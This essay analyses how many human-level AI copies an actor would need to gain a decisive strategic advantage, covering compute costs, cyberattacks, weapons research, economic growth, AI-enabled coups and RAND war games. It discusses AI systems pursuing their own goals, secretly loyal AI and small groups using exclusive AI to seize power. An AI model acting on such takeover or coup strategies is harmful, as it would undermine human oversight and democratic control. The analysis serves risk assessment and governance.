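### Which arguments need millions of copies

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 essay on the blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky argues that AIs no smarter than people could overpower humanity if there were enough of them. He assumes that a human-level system costs far more to train than to run. The computing power used to train it could then run several hundred million copies for about a year each, more than 1,000 times the number of people who worked at Google at the time.

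This argument depends almost entirely on the number of copies. A fleet of 10,000 is 30,000 times smaller than one of 300 million, and far too small to compare to the world's population. Karnofsky was worried about AI systems pursuing their own goals, but the number of copies would matter just as much to a human owner who wanted to overpower everyone else.

AI 2027 needs fewer copies because each one is fast. In March 2027 OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of a model called Agent-3, which together match 50,000 of the best human programmers working at 30 times normal speed. By September it has 300,000 copies of a better model at 50 times human speed. (The forecasters have since moved their median dates later.)

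In the scenario's compute forecast, OpenBrain has the equivalent of 400,000 H100s for its AI researchers in early 2027, enough to run about 300,000 copies at 1.3 accelerators each. If each copy needed 100 accelerators, the same chips would run only 4,000 copies. That would slow OpenBrain down, but not in proportion to the drop in copies. Even the workforce of 200,000 speeds up algorithmic progress only fourfold in the scenario, because each extra programmer adds less when there aren't enough chips for experiments.

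Bostrom's argument depends on AI speeding up its own improvement enough to outpace everyone else, not on any particular number of copies. A few brilliant copies might do this.

### What 10,000 copies could do in a year

The costly fleet in the earlier examples has a million accelerators and runs 10,000 copies. If they work at human speed without pause, their labour over a year is:

10,000 copies × 8,760 hours ÷ 2,000 hours per worker = about 44,000 worker-years

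Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, puts the average American's working year at around 1,800 hours, which would make the total 49,000. The table uses the lower figure. The National Security Agency's size is secret, so its row uses outside estimates.

| Workforce | People | Fleet's labour, compared with theirs |
|---|---|---|
| National Security Agency | 30,000–40,000 | 110–150% |
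| Alphabet, Google's parent company | About 183,000 at the end of 2024 | 24% |
| Researchers in the United States | Roughly 1.5 million | 3% |
| Research and development workers worldwide | About 20 million | 0.2% |

The fleet would be more flexible than any of these workforces. Its owner could assign all 10,000 copies to codebreaking on Monday and to contract law on Tuesday. But the fleet would still be a small part of one country's research effort.

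If the copies ran at ten times human speed, the fleet would do 438,000 worker-years of work in a year. At 100 times human speed, it would do 4.4 million, nearly three times as much as all American researchers do.

Running each copy faster usually reduces total output, though. The AI 2027 compute forecast estimates that 1,000 specialised chips of a kind that might exist in 2027 could run either 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second or 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens a second. Each copy is 30 times faster in the second arrangement, but the chips produce about one-fifteenth as many tokens in total. An owner would want that speed for urgent work, such as responding to an attack, but not for most research.

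The quality of the copies may matter more than either. Forethought cites a study in which workers three standard deviations above the average were 25 times as productive as the median worker. If every copy were that productive, the fleet would do the work of 1.1 million median workers.

That multiplication works when output simply adds up. For a problem that ordinary workers almost never solve, quality can matter much more. This table uses invented odds and treats each worker-year as an independent attempt:

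| Copies | Chance of success per worker-year | Chance that the fleet succeeds within a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in a million | 4% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in a million | 99% |
| 230 | 1 in 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | Almost certain |

Here, 230 excellent copies are far more likely to succeed than 10,000 ordinary ones, so an actor seeking a breakthrough might manage with a small number of copies. Running a country's tax offices would still require a large number, however clever each copy is.

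### Cyber operations

Relatively few copies could do a lot of damage by hacking. The AI Security Institute's simulated attack takes a human expert 20 hours, so 10,000 copies working nonstop at that speed could attempt it 84,000 times in a week. Real military networks are much harder to attack, but a few hundred copies could plausibly run a serious campaign against one country, and a few thousand could attack several at once. In the AI 2027 scenario, American defence officials see a critical advantage in having thousands of copies of a model that is slightly worse than the best human hackers.

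The scenario also illustrates the limits. After China steals one of OpenBrain's models, the American president orders cyberattacks on China's leading AI company. They do little serious damage because China has cut its most important data centre off from outside networks.

An attack may also reveal the flaw it uses, so defenders can fix it, and most computer systems recover eventually. To dominate the world this way, an attacker would have to disable every rival's nuclear weapons at about the same time and keep them disabled, because retaliation from even one missed submarine could be fatal.

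Rivals could also find the same flaws. Anthropic and OpenAI independently found weaknesses in internet cryptography, so neither had that knowledge to itself for long. A small fleet could cause terrible damage through hacking, but I expect this would help with another route to power more than it would provide lasting control by itself.

### Weapons research

A large weapons laboratory employs something like 10,000 people, so about 2,300 copies could match its working hours. They could design weapons and run simulations, but they couldn't obtain materials, test prototypes, build factories or train troops. Designing faster also doesn't shorten physical processes such as the cooling of metal. Even Amodei, who expects millions of fast copies, accepts that the response time of the physical world may limit them.

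Forethought argues that AI from a single project could do more intellectual work on military research in a few months than the rest of the world does in a decade. The argument assumes millions or billions of copies. The costly fleet would need more than 450 years to do as much as the world's 20 million research workers do in one year. Only some of those workers research weapons, so the comparison slightly overstates the fleet's disadvantage in military research, but the owner would clearly have to choose a few projects.

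A pathogen might need less industry than a new aircraft or missile, but it is a poor tool for domination because it could also kill the attacker's own population. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argues in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that defences could also improve. Cleaner indoor air might cut transmission by a factor of 4, instant detection of infection by a factor of 3, and a stronger immune response by a factor of 1.5, for a combined factor of 18. If each infected person would otherwise infect ten others, they would now infect fewer than one on average, and the outbreak would shrink. These are rough guesses, and a country would need most of the defences in place before an attack.

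Rival governments would have time to respond to most other weapons. They could watch test sites and factories by satellite, steal designs, or threaten nuclear retaliation. They could also attack the data centres running the AI. A million accelerators occupy a few enormous buildings whose locations are public, and in the AI 2027 scenario the White House asks the Pentagon to plan strikes on Chinese data centres. Cheap copies could move to thousands of smaller sites, but far fewer sites could run expensive ones.

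The hydrogen bomb is a discouraging precedent for anyone hoping to dominate through weapons research. The American lead lasted only about three years.

### Economic growth

An actor could also try to become so rich that nobody could resist it. This needs by far the most copies.

Running the costly fleet costs about $26 billion a year, or $600,000 per worker-year. If each worker-year produced $1 million of value, the owner would have $44 billion in revenue and roughly $18 billion in profit. That would make it a very successful company, but its revenue from the fleet would equal less than 0.1% of the roughly $50 trillion that Forethought estimates the world spends on human labour each year.

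To earn a tenth of the world's labour income at the same rate, the owner would need about 1.1 million copies and 114 million accelerators. That is more than six times the AI computing power that Stanford HAI counted worldwide.

If the owner reinvested its profits, $18 billion would pay for about 5,500 more copies at Colossus 2's construction cost, so the fleet would grow by a little over half in a year. Yet Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* finds that the world's capacity to run AI models is more than tripling each year. The owner's share of the world's AI labour would therefore shrink unless it found other money or cut the cost of each copy faster than its competitors did.

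The need to build factories and machines would also slow growth. Robots could eventually build more robots, but Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* forecasts that this will matter only after companies have deployed many capable robots.

In a contribution to Grace's guide, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gives a general argument against this route. New technologies usually spread, partly because their owners make more money by selling them widely. A small group with a technical lead is still much smaller than the rest of the world, which therefore overtakes it. Christiano estimates that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete everyone else.

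A commenter replied that the team would only need to outproduce the world's armies, not the whole world, and that it could steal wealth instead of creating it. Christiano answered that even a 1,000-fold gain would leave the team smaller than the world's militaries. He added that such a dominant firm would be more likely to have its property confiscated than to get away with stealing everyone else's. That seems right, particularly for a firm whose main asset is a few data centres.

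A company might gain political power well before it dominated the economy. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) warns that AI companies could punish a country or firm by cutting off applications it relies on. Carvalho notes that this power depends on how easily competitors can catch up with the leading models. It also requires many people to rely on the company's AI, and few would rely on a model with only 10,000 copies.

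### Seizing power from within

Someone can take over a government without outproducing or outfighting the world. There were more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, according to Forethought. Some needed only a few battalions, because the plotters prevented other forces from intervening.

People plotting to seize power normally need soldiers and officials to cooperate, and any of them might refuse or warn others. Forethought describes three ways advanced AI could weaken this protection. Leaders could replace people with AI systems that obey only them. Developers could build AI systems that are secretly loyal to a particular person or group. Or a few people could keep the most powerful AI for themselves.

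Exclusive access is the most relevant danger when copies are scarce. In this scenario, a few companies or agencies develop AI with exceptional skill in hacking, strategy, persuasion and weapons design, and their leaders restrict its use further, perhaps for good security reasons. A small group can then use the AI to plan a takeover, without relying on human experts who might object. The group might break into military robots, find legal loopholes, or convince officers that a coup has already succeeded.

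One actor might need very few copies to gain lasting dominance. A hundred copies working without pause would do as much as about 440 employees. They would occupy 10,000 accelerators, 1% of the fleet, and three months of their work would cost around $65 million. A chief executive might be able to disguise that as a research project.

High running costs would make some of Forethought's other scenarios harder to carry out. The US government employs roughly two million civilians, and the whole fleet could do only about 2% of their work. Plotters would still need human soldiers, police and administrators. Secret loyalties in the model would also help them less if the army and civil service couldn't afford to use it widely.

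But scarcity also gives leaders a convenient reason to keep AI to themselves. Forethought warns that sharing a model isn't enough if a few actors still hold most of the computing power needed for its best performance. A legislature that may use the model but can run only ten copies would struggle to check a president's office running 1,000.

The plan might fail. Forethought acknowledges that nobody knows how much better than people AI will be at political strategy, and soldiers might refuse orders even if the AI's advice is good. Opponents could go to court, strike, or use a rival developer's model to expose the plot. Forethought recommends that developers log how staff use powerful AI, require several people to approve projects that need a lot of computing power, and give auditors and legislators the same access as senior executives. It also recommends that armed forces buy AI from several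 suppliers.

A successful coup would give the plotters only one country, so they would have a decisive strategic advantage only if that country could already overcome all the others. But they might keep power for a very long time. If the price of running the AI fell five- to tenfold a year, a regime that survived its first three years could run 125 to 1,000 times as many copies for the same money. Those copies might be enough to replace the officials it had once needed to persuade.

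### Why sceptics expect a small advantage

Ord's argument about expensive inference applies here, since a system with few copies gives other people longer to react. The owner of a fleet that costs $26 billion a year also needs customers. If it rents out half the copies to cover the cost, only 5,000 remain for its own plans. Grace argues that if many parties control the copies, AI could be enormously capable in total without giving anyone a strategic advantage.

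Rivals would be improving in the meantime. Even open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, and the falling prices that let the leader run more copies would let its rivals run more too. A leader with 10,000 copies in its first year might have a million two years later, but by then several competitors could have about as many.

Physical work is another limit. A fleet of copies can plan a factory in an afternoon, but building it will still take months or years.

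### Why a small fleet might still be enough

Supporters of Bostrom's argument can accept all of this and answer that the leader should work on AI research first. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* points out that most of this work happens inside a data centre, so it avoids the delays of building factories and getting regulatory approval. The leader would start on slower physical projects only after it had much better AI.

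The leader's costs may also fall first, especially if it uses its copies to make the model more efficient. If the leader needed six months to cut the requirement from 100 accelerators per copy to ten, and its rivals needed a year, then for six months it would have 100,000 copies to their 10,000. The AI 2027 compute forecast similarly assumes that OpenBrain's most intelligent model shrinks from 10 trillion weights to 2 trillion during 2027 while becoming far more capable. That assumption isn't evidence that such savings are possible or that the leader could keep them secret.

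A government could force other companies to hand over computing power to the leading developer so that it could run more copies. In AI 2027, the White House considers using the Defense Production Act to give OpenBrain its American rivals' data centres, which would raise its share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%. This would be legally doubtful, because the Act no longer lets the president requisition property. Half of the world's AI computing power could run about 85,000 costly copies, which would do some 370,000 worker-years of work in a year, only a quarter of what American researchers do.

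The disagreement therefore depends mostly on whether a small fleet could sharply accelerate AI research. If it could, the number of copies on the first day wouldn't matter much. If it couldn't, six months with 100,000 human-level copies might be long enough for a coup or a major cyberattack, but hardly long enough to build the factories and armed forces needed for world domination.

### War games and models of an AI race

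RAND, an American research organisation that often advises the government, has tested how officials might make decisions about this. Girven reports that RAND ran 52 games in about a year, using nine crisis scenarios and totalling more than 1,400 player-hours. Each game lasts two hours, which implies an average of about 13 players per game. Players include policymakers, researchers, technologists and people from industry. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of one scenario, "Robot Insurgency". Players act as senior members of the National Security Council, discuss a crisis and recommend a response to the president.

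Another scenario, "Two Moonshots", deals more directly with lasting dominance. RAND's *Infinite Potential* report describes players debating what would happen if China built artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. They wanted the government to be able to determine quickly whether AGI would give its first owner a lasting advantage. Their views on this affected how seriously they considered measures that might help American AI development but make a crisis with China more dangerous.

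These games are evidence about how people make decisions, not about whether the advantage exists. A player who believes the first country to build AGI will rule the world may take risks that would be foolish if that country's lead lasted only six months.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) uses game theory to model the race between the United States and China as a series of strategic interactions. A RAND newsletter describes a study that found the race could become a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country hurries because it fears that slowing down would give the other a decisive edge.

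The size of the prize can change the result. In this example with invented payoffs, a higher number is better for the country making the choice:

| Its choice | If the other country slows down | If the other country races |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 3 | 0 |
| Race, when the winner gains a large advantage | 5 | 1 |
| Race, when the winner gains a small advantage | 2 | 1 |

When the advantage at stake is large, each country does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and each gets a payoff of 1 instead of the 3 it would get if both slowed down. But when the advantage is small, a country does better by slowing down if it trusts the other to do the same. High running costs might therefore make an agreement easier, if both governments expected copies to stay scarce for long enough.

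Leopold Aschenbrenner, by contrast, argues in *The free world must prevail*, part of Situational Awareness, that superintelligence will bring "a decisive economic and military advantage". His claim is about systems much more capable than a skilled person, so it could hold even if a few human-level copies gave no such advantage.

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that expecting an overwhelming and lasting advantage is itself dangerous, because it encourages an all-out race. They draw on ideas that stabilised the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War, and propose making the AI industry more resilient so that an attack on it would achieve less. Resilience would be hardest while copies were expensive, because a country would depend on a few very large data centres. Spare sites would help, but a backup for all 10,000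 copies would cost about $32 billion, based on the cost of Colossus 2.
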